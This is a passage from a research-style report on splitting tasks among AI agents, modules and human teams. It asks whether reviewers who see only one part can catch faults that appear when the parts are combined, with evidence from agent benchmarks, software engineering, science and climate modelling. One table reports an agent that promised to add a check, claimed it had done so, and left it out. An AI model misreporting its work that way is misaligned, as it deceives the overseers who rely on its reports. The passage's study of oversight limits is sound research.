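The split raised the smallest model's overall score from 27% to 85%, but Fable's only from 89% to 90%. These figures are rough because the test had just 88 cases in one program. They resemble the pattern in automated fact-checking, where splitting mostly helped weaker checkers. People also had to name the objects in advance to make the pieces separable.

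### Parallel and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four types of team:

- Independent agents worked alone, and a program put their outputs together without comparing them.
- A coordinator divided the task among agents and combined their findings.
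- Agents without a coordinator discussed the task in rounds until they agreed.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let some agents talk to one another.

Single agents and teams had the same total reasoning budget, so messages between agents left less of it for the task. The table shows average success rates for two of the team types.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with coordinator |
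| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

The financial tasks divided well. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the merger's effect on the company's operations. None needed the others' findings, and the coordinator combined the results at the end.

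In Minecraft, each action changes what the player can do next. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. In a team, a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used much of the budget.

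Kim and colleagues concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This was their most robust statistical result, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the task's structure. Single agents did much better in Minecraft than in finance, so teams also had less room to improve in Minecraft. But single agents did even better on office tasks, where adding a coordinator lowered performance by less than one point. The order of the steps therefore probably explains much of the teams' loss in Minecraft.

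A coordinator also seemed to help with missing context. The rate at which agents failed to use a fact the team had already established was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in teams with a coordinator. This is encouraging for schemes in which one person combines the pieces. However, the coordinator was a model doing the work, and nobody tested whether it would notice errors in finished work.

The results on software bugs and command-line tasks come from only 20 problems each, so small differences there may be noise.

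Comparisons between agent teams and single agents can mislead when their budgets differ. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of agent teams, including one by Choi and colleagues in which five agents debated their answers. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a simple vote on five answers without debate 74.7%. The gain over a single attempt came from having five attempts, and debating reduced it.

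Across the nine studies, teams were about four percentage points less accurate on average than single agents given several attempts or the same budget as the team. If every agent sees the same question, discussion cannot add evidence. The case for a team is stronger when each agent can read material the others have no time to read, as in the financial tasks.

### Two programmers in the same code

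A team may or may not divide the work of fixing one bug well. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the division is set and the two parts touch the same code. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. They work on separate copies and can message each other. The researchers then merge the copies and run the tests for both features.

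The features are always compatible, because a person has written code that contains them all. But pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent building both features.

Exchanging messages made the agents' edits less likely to conflict but did not significantly raise their success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by the difference between agreeing on where to edit and agreeing on what to build. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Their edits merged without conflicts, but the program failed.

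The researchers read the records of 50 failures and sorted them by cause. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their examples.

| Cause | Share | Example | Could a judge of one agent's code see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing | 42% | One agent announced where it would add some filters, and the other wrote its code as if they would not exist | No, the judge needs both parts |
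| An agent broke a promise | 32% | An agent promised to add a check, reported that it had, and left it out | Yes, if the judge knows about the promise |
| The agents failed to communicate | 26% | One asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer | Often not, since each approach may work alone |

In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature that could fail, and features failed independently, the rate for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual fall was steeper, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

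Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. If neither a pair nor a single agent can solve the broken tasks, including them lowers both success rates by the same proportion, so the finding that pairs do about half as well as single agents probably still holds.

### Parts that pass their own tests

The clearest evidence about checking comes from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark that gave two agents separate requests about one program. Some pairs of requests are complementary, so the two parts have to fit together. They won't fit if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Other pairs call for different changes to the same lines. One user may want sorting to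 ignore capitalization and another may want it in descending order. One line of code can do both, but each agent may replace the old line with one that does only what its own user asked for.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| How the agents worked | Competing requests | Complementary requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent, then the other | 54% | 77% |
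| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |
| One agent with both requests and all the tests | 98% | 100% |
| Two at once, each with the tests for its own request | 38% | – |

The last two rows matter most for oversight. Agents that could test their own part succeeded together only 38% of the time on competing requests, while a single agent with both sets of tests almost always succeeded. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on competing requests, each part passed its own tests but no way of merging the parts passed both sets of tests. A context-limited judge who ran one agent's tests in these cases would have correctly found that the agent's part passed, and approved it.

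Mediratta and colleagues kept only competing requests whose separate solutions clash, so these percentages do not show how often this happens in ordinary software. The combined work was easy to check because the researchers had written tests for it. Someone supervising an AI's research plan would usually have no such tests, so a similar failure could go unnoticed.

Much of the loss came from missing context. Giving each agent the other's request raised success on competing requests to 56%, close to the single agent's 62%. But each agent then had the whole task, so little was still divided between them. The pair also cost 2.7 times as much as one agent.

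Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code worked almost as well and cost no more than working in parallel. But the second agent sometimes deleted the first one's work. Showing agents the edit history raised the rate of these deletions from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, because agents tended to treat their partner's changes as failed attempts at their own task.

### Whether better models lose less

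More capable models do not clearly lose less performance when agents have to coordinate by themselves. Du and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 of 47 *CooperBench* tasks alone and 13 as an ordinary pair. Khatua and colleagues found the same halving with earlier models. Opus 4.8 lost about a third of its successes on complementary requests and three quarters on competing ones, but those were different tasks from *CooperBench*'s, so the figures do not show a trend.

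In the November benchmark, skill at doing a whole task alone did not carry over to doing half of it alongside another agent. On the tasks that all the models attempted, six set-ups with freely downloadable models solved an average of 72% of competing requests when one agent worked alone, compared with 62% for Opus. When two agents worked in parallel, every set-up, including the one with Opus, scored between 16% and 28%.

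However, stronger models may lose less performance as more agents share a task. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests agents that plan physical tasks together. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held up better than weaker models. None of these coordination tests used the strongest models available by December 2026, so the loss may be smaller now.

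Better rules for working together have had a more obvious effect. Du and colleagues built a system in which agents respond to problems by proposing rules, such as requiring a review whenever an interface changes. Once the group adopts a rule, the software can enforce it. With this system, pairs of Opus 4.6 agents solved 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 26 for one agent. The two-task difference could easily be chance, but pairs no longer did worse than one agent.

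Enforcement seems to be part of the reason. In another of their experiments, new teams built software that behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. An agent can read a rule and ignore it, much as the agents in *CooperBench* ignored their partners' messages.

Another approach is to prevent clashes before the work starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Each task comes with a statement of the code it will touch, and agents work at the same time only if their statements do not overlap. If one task changes an interface that another relies on, the change goes in first. This requires accurate statements and agents that keep to them. In the example of the list and the dictionary, scheduling would help only if somebody had noted in advance that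 one agent's code would call the other's function.

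## What software engineering shows about modules and review

Programmers had to fit separately written parts together long before AI agents did. One of their main remedies comes from *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which compared two ways of dividing a small program among several people. The program makes an index in which a reader can find a title by any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, then puts all the versions in alphabetical order. "Clouds make rain" therefore also appears as "make rain clouds" and "rain clouds make".

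The obvious split follows the order of the work. One module reads the titles, another makes the shifted versions, another alphabetises them, another prints the result, and a control module runs the others in turn. These modules pass information through shared tables in memory, so their programmers all have to know exactly how the tables are laid out.

In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the titles, and no other module depends on how they are stored. A module that needs the third letter of the second word of a title requests it from the storage module. The modules that shift and alphabetise the titles hide their methods in the same way. Parnas called this information hiding, meaning that each module hides a design decision from the others and its interface reveals as little as possible about how it works.

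Parnas listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change. The table shows which modules each change would affect.

| Change | Split by order of work | Split by hidden decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read titles in a new format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the titles in memory at once | Every module | Storage |
| Pack the letters into memory differently | Every module | Storage |
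| Store the shifted titles in full instead of an index to them | Shifter, alphabetiser, output | Shifter |
| Alphabetise titles only when needed | At least the alphabetiser and output | Alphabetiser |

Both splits can produce the same running program, but they differ in how much each person has to know to write, change or check a part of it. Under the first split, someone who checks the output module also has to understand something of the input module, the shifter and the alphabetiser. Parnas wrote that such a program would make sense only as a whole. He thought the second split avoided this problem, though he called that a subjective judgement. His evidence was some student projects and an argument about a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, so it doesn't show how much the better split helps on a large system.

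Parnas expected most programmers to choose the first split, which divides the work by its steps. People still often divide work this way, as the researchers did with the bomb mystery.

Information hiding is harder to apply to new problems because it depends on knowing which decisions are likely to change. Parnas knew this for his own system, so he could draw good boundaries, but he still found a mistake in his design. The shifter's interface specified an order for the shifted titles that no other module needed, which ruled out a simpler program in which the shifter produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

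### A table of what depends on what

Engineers record the links between parts in a design structure matrix. Suppose an online shop's software has four parts: customer records, prices, invoices and emails. The invoices use the records and the prices, and the emails quote from the invoices. An X in the matrix means that the part in its row may have to change if the part in its column does.

| | Records | Prices | Invoices | Emails |
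| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records | – | | | |
| Prices | | – | | |
| Invoices | X | X | – | |
| Emails | | | X | – |

There are three direct dependencies, but changes can also spread indirectly. A new price format may require a change to the invoices, which may then require a change to the emails. If indirect links count too, the emails depend on all three other parts and the invoices on two, which makes five dependencies out of a possible twelve.

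If a manager wants to offer lower prices to customers who open the shop's emails, the matrix gains one X, in the row for prices and the column for emails. Prices, invoices and emails now form a loop, so a change to any of them can reach the other two, and the total number of ways a change can spread rises from five to nine. The new link looks harmless to someone who checks only the pricing code, because the increase is visible only in the whole matrix.

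Researchers can use a program to fill in such a matrix from the code. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) did this for the Linux operating system, an open-source project, and the Mozilla web browser, which began as a company's product. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux, but its developers then redesigned it to be more modular, and it surpassed Linux. Much of the original entanglement therefore came from how people had built the browser rather than from what a browser has to do.

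MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, extended the comparison to matched pairs of open-source and commercial programs that did the same job. The open-source program was significantly more modular in every pair. The potential for a change in one part to spread to others differed by a factor of up to eight.

MacCormack and colleagues conclude that loosely connected groups of people tend to produce loosely connected designs. But causation could also run the other way. They cite Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and suggested that open-source development needs modular code to succeed. If he is right, entangled open-source projects may have failed before anyone could study them.

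A matrix that a program builds from the code shows only links that appear in the code, such as one file calling a function in another. Two files can also depend on the same unwritten assumption, for example that all prices include tax. Researchers can find some of these links by looking for files that programmers tend to change together. Nobody has to decide in advance what kind of link to look for, but this method finds a link only after people have had to change both files.

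### Requirements that no single module can meet

Information hiding works when a decision can be contained in one module. Programmers use the term cross-cutting concerns for requirements that apply to many modules, such as security, privacy and speed.

Suppose the online shop promises to erase customers' details on request. The records module deletes a customer's entry, but the name remains in old invoices, unsent emails and the error logs. The shop has broken its promise, even though each of the four parts may meet its specification.

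Programmers can sometimes make a problem like this separable. For example, they could let only the records module store names, and have every other module store a customer number and look up the name when needed. Deleting one entry then removes the name everywhere. Somebody still has to check that every module follows the rule, but different people can check different modules, because whether one module stores names doesn't depend on the others. The hard part is thinking of the rule, which requires someone to know all the places where a name might end up.

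Machine learning makes boundaries harder to maintain because training adjusts a model's parts together. Suppose a model estimates the price of flats from their floor area and number of rooms. In its training data, every flat has exactly 20 square metres per room and sells for £3,000 per square metre. Training might produce the formula £2,000 per square metre plus £20,000 per room, which gives the right price for every flat.

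Then the team that supplies the room data starts counting bathrooms as rooms, so every flat gains one room and every estimate becomes £20,000 too high. If engineers retrain the model on the new data, the only formula of this kind that fits is £3,000 per square metre and nothing per room. The weight on floor area has risen by half, although nobody changed the floor-area data. Anyone who had checked that weight separately would have to check it again.

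Engineers at Google summed up this problem in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". They were describing systems with many separate inputs, which engineers could at least list. In a large language model, training sets billions of weights together, and nobody assigns particular weights to particular jobs. Engineers can still build ordinary modules around such a model, as in the 3D editor described earlier, but this doesn't divide the model itself into parts that people can check.

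### What dependencies between teams cost

Work that crosses team boundaries tends to take longer. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, studied two departments at Lucent, a telecommunications company. They used the company's software records to measure the time between the first and last edits for each requested change. In one department, changes took about five days on average when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when they were at two or more. In the other, the averages were seven and 18 days.

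A survey of 92 people in the first department suggests one reason. They had to wait for information or a decision from colleagues at their own site about as often as from those at other sites (2.1 and 1.9 times a month). But the average wait was 0.9 days for their own site and 2.4 days for the others.

Herbsleb and Mockus also found that changes spread across sites involved more people than comparable changes at one site, and that changes with more people took longer. Distance may cause delay by increasing the number of people a change involves. But nobody assigned changes to sites at random, and a change that affects many parts of a system may need more people and more time wherever those people work.

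In a case study of another project split across sites, Herbsleb and Grinter found that integrating the components was the hardest part. The teams had plans, agreed procedures and interface specifications, but all of these could fail when something unexpected happened. People at different sites had almost no casual conversations in which to discover the problem, so they sometimes worked from conflicting assumptions without realising it.

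Other studies have compared who talks to whom with which parts depend on each other. MacCormack and colleagues summarise three, each of a single project:

- Cataldo and colleagues found that software developers finished tasks faster when their patterns of communication matched the links between components.
- Gokpinar and colleagues found that parts of a car were of higher quality when the teams responsible had matched their communication to the links with other parts.
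- Sosa and colleagues found that teams working on a jet engine usually did talk across the important interfaces, but were more likely to miss a link that crossed an organisational boundary.

These results fit the idea that people make mistakes when they don't know about a dependency. They cannot prove it, because a well-run team may talk to the right people and also do better work for other reasons.

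There is also evidence that distance need not reduce quality. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared components of Windows Vista built at one site with components built at several. The two groups of components had almost the same rate of failures after release. The study covered a single company, whose working practices may have prevented problems that would have appeared elsewhere. But the result is a good reason not to treat the Lucent delays as evidence of worse software.

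### Whether organisations match their designs

A company can reduce these costs by giving closely linked work to people who can easily talk to each other. The mirroring hypothesis predicts that organisations will do this, so that the ties between people match the links between the parts they work on. In the shop example, the people who write the invoices would work closely with those responsible for records and prices.

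Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies of this idea in *The mirroring hypothesis*. They counted shared employers, shared workplaces and regular communication as ties. The table covers the studies that described how organisations work and leaves out those that measured how well organisations perform.

| Type of organisation | Studies that supported mirroring | Partly supported it | Did not support it |
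| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms and industries | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Open collaborative projects, mostly software | 44% fully or partly | (included at left) | 56% |

The second row is compatible with the finding that open-source programs are more modular, because the two comparisons measure different things. MacCormack and colleagues compared the software designs of open-source communities with those of firms. Colfer and Baldwin looked at whether people who work on linked parts also have ties to one another. Open-source contributors often don't, and Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let them coordinate in other ways. It probably helps that they can all read all of the code, which a context-limited judge cannot do.

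Mirroring can also trap a company in an outdated design. If each team knows only its own module, people may not notice when the modules should change. MacCormack and colleagues cite a study by Henderson and Clark of companies that made photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. A different company took the lead with each new generation of equipment, because the leading firms' knowledge reflected the old arrangement of components and they failed to respond well when it changed.

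Colfer and Baldwin therefore recommend partial mirroring in industries where technology changes quickly. With partial mirroring, teams still divide the work along module boundaries but also learn about other modules.

### What an integrator has to know

The same question arises when a company buys its components from others. An integrator is a person or organisation responsible for whether the pieces work together. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (2001), Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt studied how integrators deal with aircraft engine control systems. They concluded that firms whose products combine many technologies need more knowledge than they use to make their own parts.

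Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt give two reasons. Some technologies develop faster than others, so a new version of one component can upset its balance with the rest. Firms also cannot predict all the ways components will affect one another in the finished product. In a related article, *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) criticise the assumption that a firm that stops making a component can also stop learning about the technology behind it.

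Checking a component only against its interface can miss problems it causes elsewhere. Suppose a supplier promises that a new electronic controller will fit the old mountings, use the same power and respond twice as fast. The integrator can test all three promises without knowing much about electronics. But a faster response may make a fuel valve open and close more often and wear out sooner. The supplier promised nothing about the valve, so only someone who understands both components would think to test it.

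This evidence comes mainly from one industry, with examples from others. It shows why an integrator can benefit from knowledge beyond the interface, but not how much of it an integrator needs or how often firms fail without it.

### Reviewing a change whole or in two parts

Software teams usually check work in pieces as well. A programmer proposes a change, often called a pull request, and a colleague reads the altered lines before they become part of the program. The colleague can usually read the rest of the code, but doesn't have to.

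di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether reviewers do better when a mixed change arrives in separate parts. They recruited 12 professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. Everyone first practised on a simple Pac-Man-style game by adding three features to it.

The reviewers then checked about 100 lines of changes across seven files. Some lines controlled how a new enemy behaved, and others moved code that all the enemies used into one shared place. The researchers had planted three faults. Half the reviewers received everything as one pull request, and the other half received the two changes as separate pull requests. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect.

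| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 14 | 14 | – |
| Planted faults found (out of 42 chances) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.2 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more faults, and both groups missed more than half of the faults. Only one of the 28 reviewers found the third fault. With so few people, though, a moderate effect in either direction might not have shown up in the results.

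The drop in false alarms is encouraging but uncertain. Di Biase and colleagues tested six main outcomes for faults, comments and time, without adjusting for the number of tests. If splitting affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about one in four. A single person also decided which comments were false alarms.

Screen recordings suggest that splitting a change might reduce false alarms by leading reviewers to look at more context. Reviewers with separate pull requests more often opened related files before making a judgement. One reviewer of the combined change wrongly complained that only one class used a certain piece of code, a mistake that opening related files would have exposed.

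The experiment is weak support for oversight schemes that divide the checking among several people, because every reviewer in the split group read both parts and could open the whole program. A closer test would give some reviewers only one part and include both ordinary faults and faults that appear only when the parts run together. Comparing how often reviewers caught each kind would show how much the missing context mattered.

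### Reviewing code written by AI

Since 2025, reviewers have also faced the problem that AI can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year.

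Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
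| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests roughly tripled. Of every 100 pull requests before, about 11 had no human review. A later period of the same length produced about 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many. Reviewers were still active, as the number of pull requests on which someone wrote a comment rose from about 39 to 65.

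He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase than to submit a new feature.

But these measures would miss many entangled faults. Engineers can undo a change only if they know which one caused the trouble. When two changes are harmless separately but fail together, engineers may fix the problem with a third change and leave both originals in place. He and colleagues didn't have data on which files each change affected, so they couldn't trace a repair to the changes that made it necessary. They also had no direct measure of defects, breakdowns or how hard the code had become to maintain.

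By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests and was reviewing most of them. Reviews could therefore miss errors that the writing and reviewing models share. The study did not test for this, and it cannot show whether automated review caught more or fewer faults than the human reviews it replaced.

AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval, even after adjustment for author, month and size. This may be because AI-written code is harder to understand, or because engineers use AI for more complicated jobs. The company labeled the changes as AI-written or not, and He and colleagues could not see how it decided.

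Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Entanglement may explain the difference, since old code often contains undocumented dependencies that could make it harder to change. But the newer codebases also used more modern technology, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

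*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower.

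That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally instead of pull requests. To see how this can happen, suppose nine people each submit ten AI-written changes and colleagues review 80% of them, while a tenth person submits 90 and colleagues review 30%. Overall, colleagues reviewed only 55% of the AI-written changes. But the average rate across the ten contributors is 75%, because the prolific one counts no more than the others.

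Something similar seems to have happened in the real data. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, when the study found no traces of AI in any pull request, and it later dropped below 30%. Part of the gap in review therefore reflects who was submitting the code, and simply comparing AI-written changes with the rest would attribute the whole gap to AI.

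## What the division of labour in science shows

Programmers who review a change can usually read the rest of the program, but scientists often rely on results they could not check even if they had all the data, because they lack the training, equipment or time. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) illustrates the division of labour in science with a physics article by 99 authors about particles that contain charm quarks. One of the authors, William Bugg, told Hardwig how the team had worked. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent roughly another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 events and found 47 that involved charm. One group needed 60 person-years to analyse about a third of the data. If the others worked at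 the same rate, the whole project took roughly 280 person-years.

Many of the 99 authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

### A chain of people who each know one thing

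Hardwig describes the general pattern with five people and four facts, which he calls m, n, o and p:

- A knows that m is true.
- B knows that n is true.
- C knows that A knows m, and also knows that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and also knows that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding p, or the group knows p although no single member does.

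As the integrator, D needs to know what follows from n and o, but not how B and C established them. This is efficient as long as n means the same to D as it did to B. Suppose B has found that a detector misses one charm event in ten, and D uses this to correct the team's count. If B tested the detector with a weak beam and the team used a strong one, the correction may be wrong. B's finding is true and D's reasoning is valid, but the statement B gave D left out a condition that D was relying on.

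Hardwig thought people without the relevant training could do little to check an expert's reasons. They can ask other experts how good this one is, or look for signs of bias or dishonesty. Even scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and looks suspicious. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* is more reassuring and points out that scientists have indirect ways to assess the work they depend on. Checking a colleague's reputation can expose carelessness or dishonesty, but it helps less with the detector problem, because B is competent and honest.

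### Why teams grow

Jones (2009) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that scientific progress increases this dependence. Each generation of innovators may have more to learn than the last before it can contribute. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need teams. In Jones's data on inventors, age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all rose over time.

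Other trends, such as cheaper communication or more expensive equipment, could have made teams larger. Jones found more specialisation and teamwork in fields with a deeper body of knowledge, which is harder to explain by cheaper communication alone. But the data cannot show how entangled the members' knowledge was, because a team of specialists who each finish a separable part looks the same in these records as a team whose members have to work everything out together.

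### Disciplines and universities

Studies of research projects come closer to showing what goes wrong. *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2003) compares projects that involved different numbers of disciplines and universities. A later version of the study, listed in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, covers 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999.

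Projects with more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with fewer, which suggests that fitting together knowledge from different fields was not the main difficulty. Projects with more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped slightly.

This suggests that distance or differences between institutions mattered more than entangled knowledge, but does not rule out entanglement. A wider range of disciplines may bring better ideas, and that gain could hide a loss from failing to combine them. The number of disciplines is also a poor measure of entanglement, because a biologist and a statistician may divide a project easily, while two biologists who study the same cell may have to discuss every step.

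Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 research projects. Projects produced more when researchers coordinated more, especially by dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge to one another. Projects with more universities coordinated less and produced fewer outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. In a statistical analysis, the lack of coordination explained the shortfall.

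Suppose, for example, that each extra university goes with one fewer coordination activity, and each activity goes with 0.3 more outcomes. We would then expect 0.3 fewer outcomes per extra university. If the actual drop is about that size, the loss of coordination accounts for all of it. But the same figures could arise if struggling teams both coordinate less and produce less, so the analysis doesn't prove that more coordination would have improved their outcomes.

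It also leaves open why the researchers coordinated less. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010), a set of slides on later work, separates the effects of distance from those of differences between institutions. Distance brings delays, misunderstandings and fewer casual conversations. Institutions can differ in which journals they value, how they share out authorship and whether they promote people for work across disciplines. Two researchers who want to publish in different journals have an incentive problem even if their findings fit together.

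Funding reviewers judge a project before anyone has done it. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined more than 18,000 proposals to an Australian funding programme over five years. Proposals that combined more distant fields were less likely to win funding, even after adjustment for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

Entangled knowledge could explain this if each reviewer knew one field and so missed the value of combining it with others. Alternatively, reviewers may have preferred work in their own field, or the interdisciplinary proposals may have been weaker. Funding rates cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

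### Climate models and the parts that cover for each other

Entanglement is easier to see inside a climate model, where researchers can look at the parts directly. A climate model is a program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. Its core applies well-established physics to a grid of large cells. Modellers use approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes that are too small for the grid.

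These formulas contain adjustable numbers, such as one that might control how readily air takes up moisture. Modellers tune these numbers by changing them until the results match known observations. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, notes that the formulas for clouds typically contain more than two dozen such numbers, and that most have no clear physical meaning. Modellers therefore cannot look up the right values in a physics book, and instead judge a value by how well the whole model behaves with it.

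Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg had argued in 2010 that scientists may therefore be unable to trace a model's errors to particular parts. They said that climate models have only "fuzzy" modularity, for several reasons:

- The modules influence one another throughout a simulation, instead of each finishing its work and handing over a result.
- Modellers build and test a new module inside an existing model, so they fit it to whatever is already there, including the flaws.
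- Models contain kludges, which are clumsy fixes that work for the moment. Later parts may come to depend on them, which makes them hard to remove.

Tuning can also make errors cancel. Suppose a model has to reproduce the total cooling from clouds and dust, and its dust module is wrong. The table uses invented units.

| | Cooling from clouds | Cooling from dust | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
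| Real climate | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Tuned model | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Tuned model with a perfect dust module | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Real climate with twice the dust | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Tuned model with twice the dust | 16 | 18 | 34 |

The tuned model gets the total exactly right although both parts are wrong. If a colleague then supplies a perfect dust module, the total falls to 21, which is wrong. A checker who judged the new module by the model's results would reject it. Somebody has to change both parts together, as in the earlier design whose two parts had to match.

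The errors stop cancelling when conditions change. With twice the dust, the model overstates the cooling by 4. Modellers can then see that something is wrong, and the dust is an obvious place to look, but a real model has far more than two parts, which makes the source of an error harder to find.

Lenhard contrasts such models with the watches in Simon's parable. The watchmaker Hora can finish a subassembly and know that it is good before it goes into a watch. Good subassemblies might still interact in unexpected ways once they are together, but Lenhard calls this a weaker problem. The stronger problem is that a tuned module may have no standard of its own to meet. The 2016 draft of *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* says that modularity degenerates in simulations, while the published version says, slightly more cautiously, that it "tends to" do so.

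### Testing hypotheses in groups

The argument extends a point that the physicist Pierre Duhem made in the early twentieth century. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. Suppose a chemist thinks a liquid boils at 80°C, and the thermometer reads 77°C when it boils. The hypothesis may be wrong, the thermometer may read too low, or the air pressure may be below normal. The chemist can deduce only that at least one assumption is false. Bob was in the same position in the factoring debate, where he knew that one of Alice's claims was false but not which one.

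The chemist can easily test each assumption without involving the liquid, by putting the thermometer in melting ice and reading a barometer. A tuned number in a climate model often can't be tested separately like this, because modellers chose it for its effect on everything else. Duhem's problem is universal, but it is much worse when people have adjusted the assumptions to fit one another.

### How modellers trace errors anyway

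O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replied that modellers do find the sources of errors. Lenhard and Winsberg themselves accepted that modellers had found some, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that finding them is impossible.

O'Loughlin describes a 1995 study of 15 models by Gleckler and colleagues. In some of the models, the calculated ocean heat flow went the wrong way, northward in much of the southern hemisphere. The researchers suspected the clouds, so they compared the models' cloud effects on radiation with observations and found large differences. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones, the heat in the southern hemisphere no longer flowed the wrong way. In the table above, this would be like measuring the cooling from clouds directly, which gives 20 and shows that the 16 is wrong.

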